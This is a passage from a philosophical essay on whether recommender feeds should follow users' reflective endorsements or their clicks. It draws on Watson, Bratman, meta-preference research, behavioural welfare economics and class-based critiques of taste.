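Watson's own solution is to reject premise 1. He argues that authority comes from a person's values, which are not desires about desires. A person's values are the ends and principles that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. She can desire something without valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly, for example, may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so.

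On Watson's view, people who deliberate usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not by inspecting their desires. If the viewer concludes that an hour of gossip is not worth it, she will also want her craving not to determine what she does, but that second-order desire follows from her judgment and gets its authority from it. Meta's question about whether a video was worth the viewer's time is therefore closer to Watson's view than to Frankfurt's, because she answers it by evaluating the video rather than her desire to watch it.

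The viewer's values, in Watson's sense, need not favour lectures. He notes that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them, as we value a good dinner when we are hungry. The viewer could consistently judge that gossip is worth watching on evenings when she fancies it, and that losing her taste for it would be a small loss. She could also find that her disapproval does not reflect her values. Watson describes people who were brought up to avoid divorce and are still averse to it, though they see no justification for staying married. He groups such attitudes, instilled by upbringing, with the appetites because they persist regardless of the person's judgment.

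One can still ask whether a person's values are worth having. Watson replies that a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of others she accepts, and that if she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left from which to judge. Questioning therefore ends in her outlook as a whole, which doesn't need a single highest value. This is a better stopping point than a decision to stop, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Watson admits that people have conflicts they cannot resolve, and is inclined to think that someone with severely divided standpoints has no standpoint at all.

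Values are also difficult to infer from behaviour, as Watson acknowledges. If an alleged value never inclined a person to act, that would count against her having it, so a platform could reasonably doubt someone who claims to love lectures but has never finished one. Beyond such cases, the platform would have to ask people what they value, and their answers may mislead. Watson notes that some desires temporarily affect a person's judgment, so that she thinks their object worthwhile only while she has them. This is another reason to be wary of questions asked straight after a clip.

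### Policies about what counts as a reason

Bratman agrees with Watson that adding further levels of desire achieves nothing, but he keeps a kind of hierarchy. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the observation that adults reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as persisting through time. Bratman gives authority to what he calls self-governing policies. These are general intentions about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do, according to the review of *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The viewer might have a policy of giving no weight, on work nights, to the fact that a clip looks juicy.

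Such a policy has authority because it helps to make someone the same person over time. Bratman takes from John Locke's tradition the idea that connections between mental states help to do this. Plans and policies create many of these connections, since a plan made today refers forward to the same person's acting on it tomorrow. A passing wish creates far fewer. Policies therefore have a better claim than other attitudes to represent where the person stands, whichever level they are on.

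This stops the regress by denying that authority can come only from higher-order endorsement. It also answers Watson, because a policy is more than another desire. The main doubt raised in the review about the foundation is that Bratman relies heavily on a theory of personal identity that he does little to develop. A policy can also organise a life without deserving to do so. The Deferential Wife could have a firm policy of giving her own wishes little weight, and it would connect her past and future very effectively.

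For the gossip viewer, the answer depends on whether her disapproval has become a policy. If she only winces when she notices what she is watching, it has not. If she has settled on a rule for work nights and normally plans around it, resenting it on a particular Tuesday does not cancel it. If her policy were more permissive about leisure, the answer would favour letting her watch.

Policies may be the easiest of these states for a platform to detect, because they last and leave traces, such as a topic that someone muted months ago and never restored. These traces still need careful interpretation. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, considers Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before the Sirens sang. Ulysses managed himself successfully, but Bratman denies that he governed himself over time, because the ropes prevented him from governing himself while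 they sang. The strict time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested resemble the ropes in this respect.

Changes of mind are also hard to interpret. A viewer who blocks gossip on Monday and unblocks it on Tuesday may have no policy about it, or she may be doing what Bratman describes, keeping a larger plan while revising its parts, as when a law student switches from criminal law to tort law. Her plan might be to have restful evenings, and whether that includes gossip might depend on the week. An endorsement score for each clip would miss that plan, but a setting that let her describe it in words might capture it.

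Even when the viewer's policy is known, it doesn't directly determine a ranking. The review questions Bratman's treatment of a person whose policy is to give no weight to her desire for revenge. She might still reason from the thought that revenge is justified, which is different from reasoning from her desire for it. Similarly, the viewer could give her craving no weight and still watch a clip because her colleagues will be discussing it tomorrow.

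### Learning preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that recommenders learn what people think of their own preferences. Their concern is manipulation. A recommender that learns from behaviour can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable, and other researchers had suggested penalising systems that shift people's preferences. Ashton and Franklin object that some shifts are welcome. Only by learning a user's meta-preferences, they argue, could a system tell a welcome shift from an unwelcome one. Their table sets two kinds of dislike beside the righteous and guilty pleasures described earlier:

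| | Likes having the preference | Dislikes having it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the thing | "Righteous pleasure": enjoys a film and is glad to | "Guilty pleasure": enjoys a film and wishes she didn't |
| Dislikes the thing | "Righteous hatred": finds gossip dull and is glad to | "Guilty hatred": dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself |

Ashton and Franklin's table stops at the second level, although a footnote allows meta-preferences at arbitrarily high levels. The gossip viewer fits under guilty pleasure, but the table has no place for her resentment of the guilt. The closest they come to giving a reason for stopping there is that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, they say, without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too.

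Engineers have good reason to want stable preferences, because a system can't follow a target that moves every minute, but stability is a poor reason to give a preference authority. A prejudice or a childhood shame can be very stable. The viewer's resentment may be stable too, and then the argument gives no reason to stop at the desires below it. Ashton and Franklin also cite a work of philosophy for the claim about stability, not measurements of how long people's meta-preferences last.

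They also caution that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to be rid of it in future. They distinguish disliking a present preference from wishing something about one's later preferences, as when one author wishes to like mushrooms more. A platform that treated guilt as a request for removal would misjudge viewers who feel guilty about what they watch but are content to keep watching it.

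Their practical suggestion is that the system ask for a user's consent before showing her something likely to change her preferences, much as film ratings warn people about a film's content. It could also show her what it has inferred she likes, perhaps 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right. Asking for consent makes her answer the stopping point. But she could say yes because of the craving or no because of the disapproval, so the platform can't tell from her answer which of them it is following.

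Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender might influence the meta-preferences themselves. A platform could fill the viewer's feed with advice on productivity until she became ashamed of gossip, then hide the gossip because she was ashamed of it. To object, she would need a preference about how her meta-preferences change. Ashton and Franklin recognise preferences of this kind, and these might end the series better than stability does, because someone can object to hidden influence on her preferences at every level at once. However, that objection only rules out certain methods of influence and doesn't settle whether the platform should show her the clip.

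A related article, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), gives an example of a fairly common third-order preference. People resolve conflicts between their ethical preferences differently on different occasions, and many of them also want to be consistent. The article also argues that standards for ideal preferences, such as full information and time to think, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and would not choose to rely on calm reflection instead.

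The same article reasonably concedes in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. If a strong craving carries some weight even without endorsement, premise 1 is false and the regress never starts. But then a preference doesn't prevail just because it is higher-order, and the platform needs some other reason to give endorsement the weight it does.

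### The reply that few people climb so high

Designers could argue that they can ignore most of this objection because hardly anyone has settled views about their views about their desires. If the series normally ends at the second level, a platform can serve that level and make exceptions for the few people who go further.

This is plausible as a claim about psychology, and Frankfurt's remark about "saving fatigue" suggests that he would agree. It also means that a platform wouldn't have to ask an endless series of questions. But it doesn't answer Watson's objection, since a desire doesn't gain authority by going unquestioned. Someone with no third-order desire about her disapproval of gossip may be at peace with it, or may never have considered whether to keep it.

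The gossip viewer's resentment is fairly ordinary, much like that of people who are sick of dieting or of feeling that every evening should be useful. Such people are probably more common among users with guilty pleasures than among users in general, and reflective ranking would change recommendations most for users with guilty pleasures. Some may discover their resentment only when a platform starts acting on their disapproval and the gossip disappears.

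A platform could allow for this by making every such change easy to undo. If the viewer had asked for less gossip and came to resent the change, she could reverse it. But she might also reverse it because she had given in to the craving she had asked the platform to guard against, and the platform would record the same tap in both cases.

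## The objection that the reflective self is not the true self

Critics of engagement ranking often write as though a person's considered wishes reveal who she really is. Brown, for instance, thinks an unhappy lawyer's wish to paint is more truly hers than her daily practice of law. Some economists reply that nobody has a consistent underlying self to uncover. Other writers accept that people are divided between reflection and impulse, but think impulse is sometimes the better guide. These replies are hard to combine, because if there is no true self, the impulsive self isn't the true one either.

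### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Welfare economists traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences, which do not depend on how someone presents a choice, and they judged policies by how well they satisfied those preferences. Experiments have made that assumption hard to believe. In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at what price they would sell it back. Both groups faced the same problem, since everyone went home with either a mug or some money. But the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Already holding a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the difference looks irrational. However, we cannot tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

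Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what a person would have preferred if she had reasoned without error, which usually means with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They then measure her welfare by those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. A platform does something similar if it discounts what a viewer taps at midnight because it judges that she was too tired to choose well.

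Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification depends on a strange picture of human beings, in which a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences as they turn into behaviour. Economists don't literally believe this, but Infante and colleagues think they proceed as if they did. Purification is useful only if the preferences it recovers stay the same across contexts. People's actual choices vary with context, so the consistent preferences have to come from some error-free reasoning of which each person is supposedly capable. Psychologists explain choices by such things as what catches people's attention, and they have no account of how this reasoning would work or why it would produce consistent preferences.

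Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes whichever is more prominent on the counter, the cream cake or the fruit. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not settle which is better, since nobody has shown that there is a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If they don't, he can take whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning, and his choices depend on the display just as Joe's do. If someone insists that a rational being must always have a preference, SuperReasoner can make one up, but it would be odd to say that Joe had that preference all along.

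The gossip viewer could be in the same position. She finds the explainer about interest rates engaging if it is at the top of her feed and enjoys the gossip clip if that is there instead, and neither choice has to be a mistake.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent is simply system 2, which is the forward-looking decision-maker in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. In the psychological theories that use these terms, the fast system 1 evolved first, and the slow system 2 helps when system 1 runs into difficulty. That gives no reason to expect system 2 to rank every option consistently by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues give system 2 fixed values for the content and for the user's time. If those values changed with the hour or the order of the feed, there would be no single answer to how much worse off a long session had left the user.

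Infante and colleagues allow exceptions to their argument. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who pays the higher price has clearly made a mistake. They also accept that a two-system model may fit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their argument is therefore weakest for people whose use of an app resembles addiction, and strongest for someone who watches slightly more gossip than she says she would like.

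### Joe at the mirror

Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2022) describes Hausman's example of someone who cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for it, but occasionally binges on it and regrets it immediately afterwards. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. He infers this from ordinary facts about her, such as her regret, rather than from a theory about an agent inside her.

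Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *On the Econ within* with a fuller story about Joe. He consistently says that his health and appearance matter a lot to him, and that small pleasures matter too. He admires resolute people but thinks it possible to be a slave to one's resolutions. Faced with the cake in the cafeteria, he decides that today is a day for spontaneity. Later, he notices his waistline in the mirror and deeply regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have stood at the counter regretting that he had to eat fruit. Hausman's inference works only if the regret at the mirror counts and the regret at the counter does not. Asking Joe which moment shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

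This is a good answer if people's judgments vary as much as Joe's, but Infante and colleagues invented Joe. By contrast, Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction even while taking the drug. A platform could investigate whether a typical viewer is more like Joe or the addict by asking her about gossip before she watches it, just afterwards and the next morning. If she gives the same answer every time, it hardly matters which moment is authoritative.

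The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a formal method in this spirit. They first discard any choices that are clearly mistakes. They then treat one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice changes with the context, they leave the question open. Infante and colleagues call this criterion rather unhelpful, but Thoma (2020) defends it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* as a way to respect people's own views without inventing hidden preferences for them. The method would only partly work for a feed. If a viewer always chooses one kind of clip over another, the platform can rank them accordingly. If she picks gossip at night and explainers at lunchtime, the method gives no ranking, so the platform needs some other way to decide which to show first.

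Thoma agrees with much of the attack on hidden preferences. If people have them, every inconsistent choice must be a case of weak will, which is implausible. The students who asked $7.12 for their mugs, for example, were not giving in to temptation. If hidden preferences are only what a person would want under better conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. Thoma imagines that if she knew all publicly available information, she would no longer want to read or learn. That doesn't mean she has no interest in learning today. A feed designed around what a viewer would want if she were fully informed might contain no explainers.

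Beck tries to defend purification by defining it in terms of coherence. On his account, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together rationally but otherwise stayed as close as possible to what they are now. For example, rationality requires that if she intends to stay healthy, and believes that this means choosing fruit and that the choice is up to her, she also intends to choose fruit. Someone who has the other attitudes but lacks that last intention is incoherent, whatever psychological process led to it. Beck compares purification to tidying a room, whereas on the inner-agent picture it is more like peeling an onion.

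There may be more than one way to make a person's attitudes coherent. Suppose the gossip viewer intends to spend her evenings only on things that are worth her time, believes that this rules out gossip, and intends to watch gossip anyway. She could become coherent by giving up either the gossip or the resolution. Beck acknowledges that several repairs may be equally close to a person's present attitudes, and thinks defenders of purification will have to rely on some minimal assumptions about what is good for people. This is a problem for reflective ranking, because its appeal was that a platform could follow what the viewer endorses without taking a view about what is good for her.

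### Better off in whose judgment, and when?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler are the best-known advocates of nudges, which steer people towards certain options without removing any others. They say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends this standard with cases that need no elaborate theory. A man with heart disease wants to take his pills but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends reminders. A student wishes she drank less, learns that most students at her university drink little, and is glad to cut down. Sunstein describes people like her as containing a planner, who has second-order preferences, and a doer, who has first-order ones, and the nudge helps the planner. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had an issue with self-control.

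Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply with the same title, accepts that the standard makes sense in such cases but doubts that they are as common as Sunstein thinks. He objects that "any issue" is a very easy condition to satisfy, and that Sunstein's question began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. For phones, the same test favours his view less, since most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits on themselves when offered the chance.

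Sunstein concedes that some preferences do not exist until someone presents the choice. Mary is happy with the cheap health insurance plan she gets by default, but she would have been just as happy if the default had been an expensive plan with better cover. In her own judgment she is better off either way, so her judgment cannot determine which default to use. Sunstein concludes that we then have to inquire more directly into her welfare. Sugden thinks the problem is more serious, since even her contentment may not last. A patient may agree to an operation after his doctor emphasises the benefits, then have second thoughts after reading a website that emphasises the risks. We can't use his judgment to choose between these contexts if it depends on which one he is in.

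Recommenders routinely create Mary's problem. A viewer who has been shown lectures for a month may say in a survey that they were worth her time, but she might have said the same about gossip if she had been shown that instead. Both answers could be sincere, and a platform that had collected only one would be wrong to infer from it what she wanted before the month began.

### Valuing opportunity instead

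Sugden proposes to value people's opportunity to get what they want when they want it, whether or not their wants are consistent, instead of looking for their real preferences. As Thoma explains his "opportunity criterion", a person's position improves whenever she gains options without losing any. Sugden belongs to the contractarian tradition in political philosophy, whose members ask what arrangements each citizen has reason to accept. He addresses his recommendations to citizens, not to a benevolent planner. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, which defends his 2018 book, he maintains that on this approach opportunity comes before welfare. A citizen may know that her choices depend on context and still want others to respect them.

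The opportunity criterion favours good search tools, working controls and a choice between several ranking systems. It counts against a platform that removes gossip altogether for viewers who say they disapprove of it. But it gives little guidance on ranking. If the explainer moves above the gossip clip and the viewer can still reach both, her options have not changed. A clip in four-hundredth place could reasonably be considered hardly an option, but then promoting any item makes another less available, and the criterion cannot compare the gain with the loss.

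The criterion also has trouble with time limits. A strict limit removes options from the person who later wants to keep scrolling, so by Sugden's standard she is worse off at that moment, even if she gave up money to have the limit. Allowing her to set one gives her an extra option today but fewer tomorrow. Drawing on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) call the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient in *Taking psychology seriously*.

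### Recommenders and the missing theory of welfare

Khosrowi and Beck bring these doubts to recommender systems. Researchers commonly say that a recommender estimates users' preferences and then finds items that are good for those users. This implies that recommenders are justified because they satisfy preferences, and that satisfying preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related, so it mostly fails to specify which preferences matter for welfare. They say it relies on old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter.

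Beck also defends preference purification, so he presumably doesn't think the task is hopeless. He and Khosrowi outline a research programme to give recommenders a proper foundation. Their complaint applies to a platform that ranks by endorsement without explaining why endorsement matters, but they aim it first at the ordinary practice of inferring preferences from behaviour.

The objection to the inner agent doesn't support engagement ranking. What a viewer taps depends on the thumbnail, the time of day and what the platform has put at the top, so her momentary preferences are at least as likely to vary with context as her considered ones. If varying with context disqualifies endorsement as a measure of her welfare, it disqualifies clicks too. A defender of engagement ranking could appeal to the opportunity criterion instead, but it doesn't favour ranking by engagement over ranking by anything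 else.

The objection succeeds against anyone who claims that reflective ranking uncovers a self that already existed. Defenders of the proposal don't have to claim this. Bratman's self-governing policies, for instance, are adopted rather than discovered. A viewer who decides to avoid gossip on work nights is making up her mind, and her decision doesn't have to match any earlier fact about her true self.

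A platform could also make the more modest claim that an endorsement score is a convenient summary of answers that vary with the question and the moment. Infante and colleagues do not object to simplifying untidy data to fit a model, which they call regularisation. For example, an economist studying unemployment may assign each job seeker one home address, although some have two and some have none, without claiming to have found where each person really lives. But a platform that treated endorsement scores this way would have to stop describing the viewer's taps as mistakes, and it would need another argument for letting the scores outweigh them.

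### Rival selves

Other opponents accept that people have a reflective side and an impulsive side, but object to the assumption that the reflective side should take priority. The economist Thomas Schelling described this division in his 1980 essay *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*. A smoker destroys his cigarettes in disgust, swearing never to smoke again, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. Schelling thought that people often behave as if they had two selves who take turns in command, one wanting a long life and the other wanting tobacco. Elsewhere he discussed a woman who, before giving birth, asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic even if she begs for it during labour. He did not assume that the doctor should follow the earlier request.

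In the ranking formula, clicks mostly come from the self in command late at night, and survey answers come from whichever self is in command when the question appears. The weight w sets how much each self influences the ranking. Schelling's description helps explain why people impose time limits on themselves, but it doesn't determine w, because each self would choose a different value.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in his 1991 article *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* that writers on self-control had covered only one side of the problem. They usually imagined a rule-following self trying to restrain an impulsive one, but Cowen pointed out that people also need to free their impulses from too many rules. For example, someone might have a drink before a party to stop monitoring what she says, or leave her laptop at home on holiday because she knows her sense of duty would lead her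 to open it. Some consumer research also finds that people later regret having been too restrained.

Cowen's point is an objection to a feed that always favours the viewer's rules, but reflective ranking does not have to do that. She can decide on reflection that she wants unplanned evenings, and that a feed meant to improve her every night would be exhausting. This preference is difficult to measure, because a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" prompts her to judge a clip as a use of time, and spontaneous viewing rarely rates well by that standard.

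### Huckleberry Finn and the chemistry student

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly makes a stronger case for acting against one's considered judgment. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't bring himself to do it. He blames this on weakness.

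In her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit. In her reading, he has come to see Jim during the journey as a person like himself, though he could not put this into words. This perception, not just soft-heartedness, stops him from betraying Jim. He acts for a good reason without recognising it as one, while his considered judgment is badly wrong.

In another of Arpaly's examples, one closer to everyday life, Emily has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry. As she goes through the programme, she becomes restless and sad. She is responding to things that, given her own beliefs and desires, are good reasons to leave, but she has never considered them together. If she quits, she will think she was weak-willed, but Arpaly thinks leaving could be more rational than staying. Suppose Emily's feed contains chemistry lectures, which she says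 are worth her time but rarely finishes, and woodworking videos, which she calls a distraction but watches to the end. A platform that followed only her stated view would help keep her in the wrong career.

These cases show that reflection can err, which is all Arpaly needs to establish that acting against one's best judgment can be rational. Opponents of reflective ranking must also show that reflection errs more often than impulse, at least in the choices people make on a feed. A few well-chosen stories can't do that, and it is easy to invent others in which reflection is right and impulse is wrong. For example, someone who grew up among racists may reject their views on reflection and still feel uneasy when a black family moves in next door.

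Huck's impulse is also very different from a tap on a thumbnail, because it grew out of a long acquaintance with Jim. Arpaly and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder have argued that people deserve more credit or blame for an action when the motives behind it are well integrated with the rest of their personality. On this view, neither reflection nor momentary attraction automatically takes priority. If we apply this idea to feeds, months of watching woodworking videos might reveal more about Emily than a single evening would, particularly if she has also started buying tools. But we can't tell from viewing time alone whether she has a real interest or a habit that she finds hard to stop.

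### What Ellie House learned from her recommendations

Ellie House, a BBC journalist, wrote in 2023 that Netflix had recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Her behaviour seems to have reflected her bisexuality before she realised she was bisexual. Brown regards her realisation as a gain in self-understanding, which he considers a part of authenticity in its own right, alongside acting on desires that one endorses.

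If the platforms had asked House in advance what she wanted, she would have answered as someone who did not yet think of herself as bisexual. Brown recognises that this is a problem for his own proposal to give users more control. If a recommender never suggested a playlist without first asking what she would like to hear, she probably wouldn't have asked for sapphic music. He sees a real risk that she would never have had the experience that made her reconsider her sexuality.

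But as Brown emphasises, the recommendations raised a question that no algorithm could answer for House, and she answered it by thinking about her life. Her case supports using behaviour as evidence for people to reflect on, but not letting it overrule their conclusions.

Evidence of this kind can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman in London who sees herself as progressive. Her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, so she infers that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to see less of her conservative relatives. In fact, the system chose the posts mainly because her address is in Whitechapel, where many Muslims live. Users often form inaccurate theories about why they see what they see. Nobody knows how many people are misled like Farah for each one who, like Ellie House, learns something true about themselves, and false conclusions are less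 likely to get press coverage.

Brown proposes that recommenders explain how they have grouped people and then ask what they want. A platform could tell a user that she often engages with content popular among LGBTQ+ people, and ask whether she would like more of it. That would preserve the prompt while leaving the decision to her, although some people would not want such a message on a screen that others might see. A less intrusive option is to reserve a few places in the feed for items that match a person's behaviour but not her stated preferences. Without such places, a platform with a high w could have kept House's playlist out of sight because she had never said she wanted it, and she would have had less reason to change her answer.

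## The charge that designers promote an elite ideal over people's actual lives

Arguments for reflective ranking tend to use similar examples of what people want on reflection, such as painting, learning the piano and spending less time on their phones. University graduates, who design most platforms and write most of the research on them, often have the same ambitions. Critics suspect that "what users want on reflection" is often a euphemism for what designers think users ought to want.

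Facebook's vocabulary gives some support to this suspicion. Fortune (2017) reported that the company thought of every user as having a "behavioral" self, made up of her clicks, likes and shares, and an "aspirational" self, made up of what she said she wanted but didn't click on. Many people told Facebook in surveys that they preferred news to frivolous content, then clicked almost entirely on baby photos and funny videos. Netflix saw a similar pattern in its star ratings. Adam Mosseri, who oversaw the news feed, said that Facebook was most popular when it served both selves. But calling the preference for news "aspirational" ranks it above the interest in baby photos, and it isn't obvious why an interest in a cousin's new baby should rank lower.

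### Taste as a mark of class

Much of the theory behind the charge comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1984). He cited surveys in which museum visits, concert-going, reading and preferences in the arts were closely linked to people's education and less closely to their social origins. He concluded that people reveal their own social position when they judge what others enjoy: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." Those who look down on easy pleasures imply that they are better than the people who enjoy them, which makes social differences look deserved.

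Bourdieu also attacked a distinction he traced to Kant, between the "taste of sense" and the "taste of reflection". Its resemblance to the distinction between momentary and reflective preferences is partly verbal, because Kant's reflective taste sets aside any personal interest in the object, while a viewer can, on reflection, endorse wanting a silly film because she needs cheering up. Bourdieu's explanation of the detached attitude is more relevant. He thought it came from a life of ease, which lets people keep their distance from necessity. Stepping back to assess one's feed may likewise come more easily to people with time and security.

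People outside the elite also have standards. According to Bourdieu, working-class people expected a picture to serve a purpose, and judged it by whether it was moral or agreeable. People with such standards can say whether a video was worth their time, but a designer may regard only some of their answers as thoughtful.

Bourdieu mainly sought to explain tastes, but the American sociologist Herbert Gans also defended them. He divided the public into several "taste cultures", from high culture to what he called quasi-folk low culture. According to ReviseSociology's *Herbert J. Gans* (2022), he believed these cultures were of equal worth and everyone had a right to the one they preferred. In a later edition of *Popular Culture and High Culture*, Gans conceded that high and popular culture had converged over 25 years, but held that Ivy League graduates still chose very differently from people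 who had only finished high school.

These accounts are old, and other sociologists have disputed parts of them. Weininger (2009) notes that Bourdieu's data came from France in the 1960s and 1970s. Leue, Weiser and Foster (1976), in *Taste Cultures and Taste Publics Critique*, concluded that neither age nor education clearly separated the audiences Gans had described. More recent evidence connects class with media habits, at least in Sweden. In a survey of 1,604 people from 2015 and 2016, *Distinctions in the media welfare state* (2017) found that social groups had distinct media repertoires. But the survey covered what people use, which may differ from what they endorse.

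Hartley (2018), in *'It's Something Posh People Do'*, came closer to measuring endorsement. Thirty-six young Danes aged 15 to 18 began keeping online diaries about their media use, and 21 completed the eight weeks. Hartley compared participants by their cultural capital, Bourdieu's term for the knowledge and habits that schools and elites reward. Those with more used Facebook heavily but called it a waste of time, felt guilty about following celebrities, and found a week without media a relief. Those with less described following the news online as fun or cosy, and did not feel guilty about ignoring politics. A 17-year-old boy said that following the news was "something posh people do". Many of those with less cultural capital gave up the week without media after one day.

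Hartley had too few participants to generalise to all young Danes. But if the pattern is common, two people with the same habits may feel different amounts of guilt, partly because of their upbringing. A platform that used only guilt as a signal would then give more weight to one class than to another.

### Insiders who turned against their own products

Another version of the charge concerns power more than taste and is aimed at the "humane technology" movement. The movement's best-known organisation is the Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris, a former product designer and ethicist at Google, founded with Aza Raskin. The spiked opinion piece *Why Silicon Valley is turning against the machines* (2019) said that the campaign against "tech addiction" came from insiders who had helped to develop the technologies they now condemned.

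The writers Moira Weigel and Ben Tarnoff criticised the movement in a 2018 article, "Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself". A notice for their episode of P2P Foundation's *Team Human* podcast summarised their view, presenting the industry's promise of less harmful products as a way for capitalism to avoid saying sorry. The episode's title was a question about whether humane technology was "capitalism rebranded".

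This objection would still apply if designers shared their users' tastes, because the same companies would still be deciding what was good for people. But someone who helped build these products may know better than most how they hold people's attention. Critics need a further argument to show that the reforms themselves are bad.

Media sociologists have made part of this charge. In *Smartphone morality*, Jansson, Fast and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of "digital wellbeing" and selective unplugging speaks mainly to fairly privileged knowledge workers. The chapter *Disconnection as Distinction* adds that not everyone is able to disconnect. For instance, a courier who gets her shifts through an app can't switch off her phone for the weekend.

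Some recent writing about feeds passes judgment on popular taste. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, complain that Netflix optimises for "casual viewing" and Spotify for "lean-back listening", and that content is getting worse as a result. They want designers to distinguish people's preferences from their "scrutinized values". But they don't say by what standard the content is worse, and someone who plays background music while she cooks may be getting exactly what she wants. They do, however, want people to scrutinise their own values, and they think their approach suits social media better than entertainment.

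### Where a designer's values enter

Even a designer who looks down on nobody has to make decisions that favour some tastes over others. One is which question to ask users, since "Did this give you something to talk about with friends?" would favour different videos from "Was this video worth your time?" Another is which content to label good, because a platform can't promote "quality" without a rule for recognising it. Researchers who sort films into ones people "want" to see and ones they "should" see make the same judgment.

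Who is surveyed can matter just as much. Suppose half of a platform's users grew up with plenty of books and half did not. On reflection, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second want a certain gossip clip in their feeds, so the true average is 40%. If the first group answers three times as many survey questions, the survey average will be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30%.

The table shows the results of using these figures in the earlier ranking formula. As before, the clip scores 0.52 for engagement, and the explainer about interest rates scores 0.40 for engagement and 0.60 for endorsement.

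| Basis for the clip's endorsement score | Score | Weight w at which the explainer overtakes the clip |
|---|---|---|
| First group's own answers | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Average of all answers received | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Average corrected for who answers | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Second group's own answers | 0.60 | None below 1 |

With w at 0.50, a platform using either average would rank the explainer above the clip for everyone, even though most of the second group would want the clip. Correcting for who answers isn't enough, because the platform would still apply an average to people who differ from it.

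Predicting each user's answer separately, as Meta does, should reduce the error. But Meta bases its predictions mainly on behaviour, so they could still fail to distinguish groups that watch equally eagerly but feel differently about it, as some of Hartley's participants did with Facebook.

Finally, designers' ideals can shape how a platform measures success. If it judges a new ranking by whether people watch more documentaries or spend less time online, it will count a viewer who happily spends longer watching comedy as a failure. Asking her whether she is glad of the change would instead show that the ranking had succeeded for her.

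### Twenty young adults design a feed

Several of these decisions appear in a careful experiment reported in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026). The participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news at least a few times a week. They had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

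Kim and colleagues classed the sources as high or low quality. They counted a news outlet as high quality if NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gave it at least 60 out of 100. CNN and Fox News passed, while Breitbart and Daily Kos failed. The researchers also counted fact-checking and science posts as high quality, and conspiracy theories and highly partisan posts as low quality. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

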